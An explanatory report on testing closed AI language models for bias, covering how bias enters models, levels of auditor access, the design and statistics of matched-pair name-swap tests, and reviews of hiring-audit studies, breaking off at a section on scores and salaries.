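# Testing closed AI models for bias: what outside researchers have found, what closed weights prevent, and how access could be granted

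## What counts as bias, and what makes a model closed

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a chat window. Employers use these models to sort job applications, and patients and doctors ask them medical questions. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a model treats groups of people or viewpoints differently without good reason. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them over the internet but don't release the models themselves. An outside auditor can often only send in text and study the output.

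### How a model produces text, and where bias gets in

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse picked up the phone because". If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.1, then even though nobody wrote a rule about nurses, most of the nurses in its answers will be women.

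The probabilities depend on the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The developer first trains the model to predict a large body of existing text, adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. In the process, the model learns the associations in that text. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that having too much or too little text about a population can lead to bias. They add that the same data can yield models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. An auditor therefore can't determine a model's bias from its training data alone, even when the developer discloses that data.

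After that, the developer usually pays people to compare or grade the model's answers, then adjusts the weights again to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Both the raters' tastes and the developer's instructions to them influence the model at this stage. If the raters tend to prefer a respectful tone towards one religion and a jokey tone towards another, the model will become more likely to write that way too.

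Bias can also enter after training through the system prompt, which contains instructions placed before the user's text, usually where the user can't see them. A company running a cookery app might write "provide healthy recipes" there. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power* that the developer's instructions come first, then those of the company that built the app, then the user's question, and that often no single party knows all of them. The researchers tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of groups, placing the same information, such as that the user is a Christian, in either the user's message or the system prompt. All six models described the groups in a more biased way when the information was in the system prompt.

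A well-meant instruction can also bias a model's answers. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence to medical exam questions, asking the model to keep diversity and equity in mind. Across 47 models, the share of answers that mentioned a race, income level or sex not stated in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A control sentence of similar length had no comparable effect. Most of the additions were harmless remarks about populations, but in 2.4% of the answers the addition changed the option the model chose, almost always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy barely changed (72.8% to 72.0%), so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. Mardian and Liu put their sentence in plain view after the question, but a hospital's software supplier could put it out of view in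 a system prompt.

Finally, output filters are separate software that blocks or replaces answers the developer doesn't want to send. If a filter blocks answers to questions about one religion more often than another, it creates a group gap even if the model itself handles both religions alike. A group gap is a difference between two groups' average outcomes in an otherwise identical test.

### Three things people call bias

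When a model ranks job applicants or recommends who should get a loan, bias means the outcome changes with a cue to group membership, such as a name. Neumann and colleagues call this allocative bias, because it affects who gets what.

Bias can also appear in the text a model writes. A model may stereotype a group, which Neumann and colleagues call representational bias, or give a curter or less accurate answer to someone who writes in dialect. They class these poorer answers as allocative bias because they regard a good answer as a resource. For an auditor, poorer answers fit more naturally with stereotyping, because detecting either requires judging the content of answers, whereas a hiring test can simply count who was picked.

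Political slant is a systematic tendency to favor one side when answering contested questions, or to argue more readily for one side than the other. The groups being compared are viewpoints, and often no agreed fact establishes what a neutral answer would be.

A model can show one of these biases and not another, because each concerns a different task and training can change behaviour on one task without changing it on the next. Results can differ even within a single subject. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 patient cases, written so that sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. The researchers first left out the patient's sex and required the models to answer "male" or "female". At a medium temperature, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time and Google's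 Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry case female. When the researchers also allowed the models to abstain, GPT-4o mini did so every time, which on its own would make it look unbiased. But when they stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses, GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 78% of cases, the highest share of the four models.

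Some of that 78% is probably noise. The researchers merged ten runs into one list for each sex and compared male lists with female lists, but they didn't compare separate batches of runs for the same sex. The overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 as they raised the temperature, and added randomness would reduce overlap even without sex bias. The study is therefore good evidence that models stop guessing a patient's sex when allowed to abstain, but weaker evidence of how much sex affects the diagnosis.

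### When the same answer for everyone is the wrong answer

Medicine sometimes has good reason to treat groups differently. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* explains that women clear the drug more slowly and may be unfit to drive the next morning. A chatbot that suggested 10 mg to both a man and a woman would pass a test for equal outputs, but it would be suggesting twice the dose the FDA recommends for the woman.

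Even this case is disputed. According to *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research*, the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for body weight, and the lower dose leaves many women undertreated. *Zolpidem and Gender* instead reports that clearance was 35% lower in women (236 against 364 millilitres a minute) and that weight did not explain the difference. It also notes that no other regulator followed the FDA. An auditor who marks a model's answer right or wrong therefore has to choose a reference and say whose it is. Clinical guidelines are a sensible source. *A Guide for the Inclusion of Sex and Gender Considerations* advises guideline writers to give separate recommendations for men and women where the evidence shows clinically meaningful differences that fit the biology, and to soften the recommendation where the evidence is limited.

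Most tests of bias leave no room for such cases. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of their own. Half call for distinguishing two groups: US law, for example, lets a synagogue restrict its search for a director to Jews. The other half call for treating the groups the same. Two scores come out of this:

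DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

For questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong group and C the number that see no difference. For questions where the right answer is "no difference", D and E are the numbers of answers that single out one group or the other. Both scores are necessary because a model that picks the right group on all 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also singles out a group on all 1,000 that don't, gets a perfect DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of only 0.5.

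In late 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on two popular older tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these question sets. Telling models to be unbiased usually worsened their DiffAware scores. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer after the instruction that neither sex was. But half of the question sets rest on value judgements, such as support for affirmative action, and someone who rejects the value will also reject the marking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging scores across the sets.

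Newer models have the same trouble, though perhaps not because they lack the ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value-based half of those questions. They had each model decide whether the situation called for a distinction before answering. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They argue that models fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to do both steps at once. That seems plausible, but asking about a distinction may itself nudge a model towards making one, and a higher DiffAware score can't rule that out. Either way, the same model can score better or worse depending on how the tester asks the question, which is called an instrument effect.

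The same text can also contain both warranted differences and stereotypes. Khan and Vaidean (2026), in *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, had GPT-4 rewrite seven leaflets on preventing heart disease, once for men and once for women. On a ten-point checklist of proper sex-specific content, the median rose from 3 to 7 in the men's versions and to 10 in the women's. One women's leaflet also stated, without evidence, that "women tend to feel more stress than men", and kept housekeeping as an example of exercise, which the men's version dropped. Fourteen leaflets are too few to show how common this is, but they show why counting differences is a poor measure of bias. A count would treat warranted advice on menopause the same as the line about housekeeping.

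### Closed models, open-weight models and levels of access

A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. They do this in a chat window or through an API, which lets a program send text to a hosted model and receive its reply. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require the release of the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full description of the model's design and enough code to run it. They argue that closed models support far fewer scientific conclusions, partly because outsiders cannot separate the model from the prompts and filters around it.

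Open weights don't imply open data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

"Closed" describes the public's access to a model. A developer may agree to give an auditor more access. The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each level allows. The table gives the parts that matter most for bias.

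| Access | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs only | Run sets of test questions; send the same input twice with only a name or similar cue changed (a matched-pair test); search for inputs that produce bad answers |
| Grey-box | Also some internal values, such as log-probabilities, the model's own probabilities for each possible next word on a logarithmic scale | Also detect shifts too small to change the word that comes out; use the probabilities to guide the search for failures |
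| White-box | Also the weights and every internal value as the model runs | Also trace an answer to parts of the model, alter those parts, and train the model further to see what changes |

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, whereas Cen and Alur consider it the minimum auditors should get and think full access is often unnecessary.

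OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. In OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues reported that 83% of 388 occupations were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one, and that words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. Outside researchers soon found similar biases using only the model's output. Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66% of the continuations involved violence. Li Lucy and David Bamman (2021) found that stories written by GPT-3 tied female characters to family and appearance and gave them less power. As Michaelov and colleagues point out, GPT-3 came without the layers that surround a hosted model today. OpenAI has since retired it, so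 nobody can repeat those tests.

Closed models still lead open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two on a common index of ability on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and its *Open-weight models* reports that in October it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

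Auditors can open up an open model, but what they find may not apply to a closed model of similar ability. The indexes that put open models three or four months behind measure ability, and two similarly able models can lean in opposite directions, as GPT-4o mini and Gemini did when they had to guess a patient's sex. Closed models are also widely used. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 71% used them (79% used open ones), and projects on closed models reached production more often. If an employer screens applicants with a closed model, an audit of an open model such as Kimi won't reveal whether the employer's model is biased against them.

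## Designing a matched-pair test and reading its result

An auditor who can only send text to an employer's model can still test whether applicants' names affect its decisions by sending each application twice, changing only the name, and comparing the answers. Economists first ran such matched-pair tests on people. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers called back more applicants with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones, although the résumés were otherwise identical. Models are easier to test than employers because they can process thousands of applications in an afternoon and earlier requests don't affect later ones. But a model's answers also vary at random and can change with the wording of the question, and an auditor can easily mistake either effect for bias.

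### From a claim to a set of pairs

The auditor starts by writing down a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "Asked with this prompt whether to shortlist accountants, this model accepts Black-sounding names less often than White-sounding ones." This claim specifies the system, the task, the groups and the outcome, whereas "This model is racist" is too vague to test.

The task should copy the real use as closely as possible. If an employer has the model score applicants from 1 to 5 and interviews everyone who gets a 4 or higher, the test should do the same, with the employer's own system prompt if the auditor can get it. The test should include plenty of borderline applications, because a résumé that the model always accepts or always rejects, whatever the name on it, can't reveal a gap. The right answer also must not depend on the person's group, which rules out cases like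 the zolpidem dose, where the recommendation differs by sex.

The auditor next chooses a cue that tells the model which group a person belongs to. A name is realistic, since nearly every application includes one, but names also hint at social class, and a model may react to one particular name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore gave each group at least two names, such as Jamal Washington and DeShawn Jefferson for Black men. A pronoun signals sex and little else. Stating the race outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman") makes the group clear, but developers train models to respond carefully to such labels, so the answer may be more guarded than in ordinary use. Many people reveal their background to a chatbot through dialect, but dialect changes the wording of the whole message, so the auditor has to show that the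 two versions mean the same thing.

Everything except the cue has to stay the same within a pair. Across the whole test, every group's names should appear on the same résumés equally often. Otherwise one group can get weaker résumés, and the comparison will reflect differences in résumé quality.

### Rating, ranking or yes/no

A yes/no question gives the selection rates that an employer or a court will want to know, but it misses any effect too small to change the answer. A rating from 1 to 5 can pick up smaller shifts, although a half-point drop matters only if somebody acts on the score.

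Ranking is the test format closest to a recruiter's task of choosing among four candidates for one vacancy, but it's also the hardest to use well. Models may favor whoever comes first in the list, so the auditor has to rotate the order. If the candidates are identical except for their names, the sensible answer is a tie, and the purpose of the test is obvious. The auditor can avoid this by using candidates of differing quality and rotating the names so that each group appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single list then looks like a test, but the average over many lists still shows whether the model ranks one group lower than the others.

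An auditor who uses only one format can't tell whether a gap is an instrument effect.

### How many pairs, and how many repeats

A model may accept a résumé on one run and reject it on the next, even when the name and everything else stay the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured this variation in models making clinical decisions. When the request was unchanged, the main model took a different action in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting the temperature to 0 did not always remove the variation, and one hosted model's decisions still differed 2.3% of the time.

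This noise floor matters because many audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the cue changes. For a yes/no decision on a single case,

flip rate = noise floor + δ²

where δ is the difference between the probabilities of a yes under the two names, and the noise floor is the average for the two names. A name that cuts the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points (δ = 0.1) adds just one point to the flip rate. An auditor could easily miss that, or mistake a high noise floor for bias. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical cases changed 14.9% of answers, which sounds alarming until one learns that harmlessly rewording a sentence changed 14.1%.

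A better measure is the group gap, in which random changes in opposite directions cancel out:

group gap = (sum over all pairs of yA − yB) / n

Here yA and yB are the outcomes for the two versions of one application (1 for yes and 0 for no, or a score), and n is the number of pairs.

Repeating each pair several times and averaging reduces the noise further. But repeats of one résumé are not independent evidence. If a model happens to dislike the name DeShawn on one particular nursing résumé, a thousand repeats will establish that quirk very precisely and reveal nothing about other résumés. With R résumés and k repeats of each, the uncertainty in the average gap is

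variance = (variance between résumés) / R + (variance between repeats) / (R × k)

Adding résumés shrinks both terms, while repeating the same ones shrinks only the second. An auditor with a fixed number of requests should therefore usually use most of them on new résumés and repeat only enough to measure the noise floor.

Young and Matthews' first set of cases had only six patients, too few to produce a finding however many repeats they ran. If race made no difference, each patient's average gap would be equally likely to point up or down, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The most extreme results are all six up or all six down, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) can't fall below 2/64, or 0.031. They were comparing seven identities with a White man, and the strictest of those comparisons needed a p-value below 0.05/7, about 0.007.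 Young and Matthews therefore relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases written by a clinician.

The auditor should settle the analysis before seeing any answers: which comparison is the main one, what counts as an invalid answer, how to correct for multiple comparisons and how small a gap would be too small to matter. Preregistering means lodging that plan publicly, with a date. The last item on the list is easy to forget, but without it a null result means little. None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons survived correction. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, which is strong evidence of equal treatment on that measure. For opioid recommendations, their first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Both are null results, but only the one on pain ratings is reassuring.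 (They didn't preregister, and they put their hypotheses into final form after seeing the first study's results.)

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an auditor sends a model 500 different résumés, each once under name A and once under name B, and asks each time whether to shortlist the applicant.

| | B accepted | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 290 | 40 | 330 |
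| **A rejected** | 22 | 148 | 170 |
| **Total** | 312 | 188 | 500 |

The model accepted 66.0% of the résumés under name A and 62.4% under name B. It accepted 40 résumés only under name A and 22 only under name B, so the gap is (40 − 22)/500, or 3.6 percentage points. The other 438 résumés got the same answer under both names and add nothing to the gap.

The standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically stray by chance, is

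√[(40 + 22) − (40 − 22)²/500] / 500 = 0.0157

or 1.57 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 6.7 points. Pairing makes a large difference here. An auditor who forgot that these were the same 500 résumés, and treated the data as two separate groups of applicants, would get an interval from −2.3 to 9.5 and conclude that nothing had turned up.

McNemar's test gives the p-value. If the name had no effect, each of the 62 disagreements would be equally likely to favor A or B. The test statistic is (40 − 22)²/(40 + 22) = 5.23, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 (an exact calculation gives 0.03). Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is statistically significant.

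Suppose this was one of 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three tasks and three formats. Even if the model had no bias, 36 independent comparisons would have an 84% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0014. The result's p-value of 0.02 is well above that. Under the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, a p-value of 0.02 would count as significant only if about half of the 36 comparisons had p-values roughly that low. So the result does not survive correction. It would need no correction if the auditor had named this comparison in advance as the single main test.

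The test is also too small to find modest gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g when a share d of pairs disagree, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

pairs. With d at 12.4%, as here, and g at one percentage point, that comes to about 9,700 pairs. With 500 pairs the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is 4.4 points. One point may sound trivial, but a tool that screened a million applicants from the disfavored group would turn down 10,000 of them because of their names.

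This design uses only one name per group, so the gap might come from those two names rather than from the groups, and even testing 9,700 pairs wouldn't fix that.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers and regulators often want the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example it is 62.4/66.0 = 0.945. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this model is well above that threshold.

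The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination. Under the EEOC's regulations (2024), a difference that leaves the ratio above 0.8 can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and one that puts the ratio below 0.8 may not if it rests on small numbers.

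The rule works poorly for a matched-pair test because the gap it allows depends on the acceptance rate. In the example, the model would have failed only if name B's rate had fallen below 52.8%, a gap of more than 13 points between identical résumés. If the model had accepted only 10% of résumés under name A, the same 3.6-point gap would have given a ratio of 0.64 and a clear failure. The rule was written for real applicant pools, whose members differ in many ways besides race, so some tolerance makes sense there. A gap between identical résumés is harder to justify. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* also reports that Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found adverse impact ratios too imprecise for strong conclusions about hiring models, and turned to changing names and pronouns instead.

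The rule's legal standing in the US is also weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the guidelines unconstitutional because under them an employer can be liable for unequal results alone. The next month OPM, the federal personnel office, removed them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. But the guidelines only interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute itself still allows claims over unequal results, and some states and cities require bias audits of hiring tools.

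Matched-pair tests may hold up better in court than the ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that Title VII forbids treating someone worse because of race, and a test that changes only the name is designed to detect that kind of treatment. It is unclear whether a court would attribute a model's reaction to a name to the employer's intent.

### A preregistered test of the test

Published audits disagree about which groups models favor, possibly partly because they use different question formats. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favored minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If that were generally true, an auditor's choice of format could determine whether a model appears to favor minority groups or penalize them.

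Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications for each of the three tasks and put each under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two sexes. They gave these to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions and ranked lists of four, with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests. Before collecting any data, they chose as their main test whether the difference between Black and White job applicants would reverse between rating and ranking.

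The estimated change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Of the 36 planned comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men, in three tasks and three formats), none was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the yes/no hiring test, the estimated gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. An interval that narrow implies that changing the name hardly ever changed the decision. But the test used only 12 résumés, and perhaps few were close enough to the hiring threshold for a name to matter.

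To check that their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. The ranking test was therefore weak at detecting disparities of the sizes in dispute. After seeing this result for hiring, they collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places in a list of four. That limit is below the largest penalty Lukk reported, 0.067 places for Asian claimants. They couldn't rule out a penalty that size in lending or triage.

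The result for ratings is less clearly null. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both confidence intervals excluded zero before correction for multiple comparisons. The lending interval, 0.016 to 0.074, corresponds to a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing if the study had made only one comparison. The hiring estimate is about half of Lukk's 0.090. A small advantage for Black names in ratings seems more likely than none. However, the advantage in hiring almost disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason before answering.

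The largest measured effect came from the order of the list. Candidates in first place gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the evidence supports saying that the position effect is about as large as the demographic effect, but not that it is larger. The paper's title claims more than that. Changing the format produced no detectable reversal, and rewording the instructions made no detectable difference, so position was the clear instrument effect. An auditor can cancel it by rotating the order, as the researchers did.

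The rewording test at first seemed to show Black applicants losing 0.32 points under one new wording. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that their schedule had put Black names on weaker résumés, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the résumés with White names. When they compared the groups on the same résumés, the effect shrank to 0.01. Matched pairs are meant to prevent this mistake by testing both groups' names on the same résumés.

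Their results also show why asking a model to rank copies of one résumé is useless as a test of bias. The models tied the four candidates every time, whether the copies differed in race or only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these lists as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of lists whose candidates varied in quality. These answers can depend on how the question is asked. When it was multiple choice and offered "a test of fairness" as an option, the models picked that option for 70% of the varied lists, and for 74% of varied lists with no racial difference.

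### Single prompts and single cues

Older audits that used one prompt and one format are still evidence about the model and prompt they tested. They are weak evidence for anything more general, and weaker still if they report flip rates without a noise floor or rankings without rotating the order. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results don't show that those audits were wrong, because the older studies tested other models with other materials, and some forced the model to put identical candidates in a strict order.

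Some results don't depend on the prompt. In the hiring experiments that Wharton describes, Tambe and colleagues tested 11 models and found slightly higher ratings for women and minorities than for White men. The differences were often just a few percentage points, but they persisted when the researchers altered the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small rating advantage in the same direction, which makes it harder to dismiss both results as accidents of wording. The model and its settings may matter more than the prompt. In Young and Matthews's study, the share of answers giving the reference patient, a White man, the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, so a gap measured at one end of that range is a poor guide to the gap at the other.

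A null result on names also doesn't rule out bias in response to other cues. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this, and they didn't measure how reliably the models inferred race from the names. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several ways of signalling the same group across 14.8 million prompts. For each combination of task and model, they counted how often a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias. This happened 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect and explicit statements often led to different conclusions from the other cues. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, since the majority may be wrong, but they are too high for one cue to represent the others.

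Different cues sometimes give the same result. Young and Matthews tried both names and stated race, and found no difference with either that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the study. But an auditor can only learn whether cues agree by trying more than one. A sensible second cue is something else that reveals group membership in the applications the employer receives, such as a women's college or a Black professional association on the résumé.

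## Testing hiring and other decisions about people

Outside researchers have tested hiring more than any other decision, partly because economists had already worked out how to test employers for bias. Their results seem to conflict. In most tests of recent models, changing the applicant's name makes no difference, or the model slightly favors women and Black applicants. When asked about pay, models still tend to favor men, and the same model can favor different groups in different studies.

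### Fourteen models and one set of applicants

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts a field experiment on human employers. In that experiment, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and recorded which applications got a reply. Gao and colleagues report that the reply rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for White-sounding names, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 2.1 points.

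To test the models, Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. Each model saw one applicant at a time, along with the firm, job title and location, and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and switched off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. They also compared men with women in thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs.

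In the table, a positive gap favors White applicants or men, and a negative gap favors Black applicants or women. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 [1.82, 2.43] | +1.92 [1.71, 2.13] |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 [−0.73, 0.02] | −5.80 [−6.12, −5.48] |
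| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 [−0.87, −0.35] | −1.85 [−2.04, −1.65] |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 [−3.50, −2.51] | −0.84 [−1.18, −0.52] |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | Dec 2024 | 52% | −0.16 [−0.40, 0.07] | −0.53 [−0.72, −0.34] |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 [−0.73, −0.01] | −0.03 [−0.29, 0.22] |
| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 [−0.61, 0.27] | −0.68 [−0.93, −0.43] |
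| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 [−1.42, −0.66] | −2.12 [−2.41, −1.82] |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 [−0.94, −0.44] | −0.41 [−0.59, −0.23] |
| Grok-4.1-fast (xAI) | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 [−0.75, −0.07] | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 [−1.32, −0.73] | −0.63 [−0.85, −0.42] |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 [−0.48, 0.21] | +0.11 [−0.14, 0.35] |
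| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 [−0.87, −0.47] | −0.18 [−0.34, −0.03] |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 [−1.91, −1.29] | −0.67 [−0.91, −0.43] |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, and Llama-3.3-70B to November 2024, a month too early.)

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. Its gap is as large as the higher of the two human figures. No later model significantly favored White applicants or men. Seven of the thirteen later models significantly favored Black applicants even after a Bonferroni correction, and two more did so only before correction. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White and male names, GPT-4o-mini favored Black and female names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap by race or gender. Its intervals rule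 out an average gap of more than half a point in this test.

GPT-5.4-mini still gave different answers to the two names in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did (5.8%). But the differences split almost evenly, 871 to 904. Gao and colleagues didn't repeat identical requests, so some or all of these differences could be random variation.

Percentage-point gaps are hard to compare between models and employers because the share of applicants they select can differ widely. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were so rare that a gap of about 3 points meant 50% more of them for White-sounding names. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so its gap meant only 2% more acceptances for White-sounding names, but about a quarter more rejections for Black-sounding ones. The worst result by the four-fifths rule comes from a later model, Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted few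 applicants and favored women by 5.8 points, giving men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

### How firm the reversal is

The evidence on models released since 2024 covers thirteen models from eight developers, none of which showed a significant gap in favor of White applicants. The evidence on earlier models comes from GPT-3.5 alone, and other tests of that model don't all agree with this one. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies that had the same version of GPT-3.5 screen résumés. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither, though it did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

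Gao and colleagues also suggest that models have moved toward neutrality as training methods have matured. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants.

A yes/no question can also miss differences in how a model rates applicants. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3's average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time. If losing three required qualifications doesn't change a decision, a different name is unlikely to. This is less of a concern for the models in Gao and colleagues' study that accepted about half of the applicants, but it could matter for GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted 78%. Gao and colleagues also don't explain why GPT-oss-120b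 accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test under the same prompt.

### Scores and salaries

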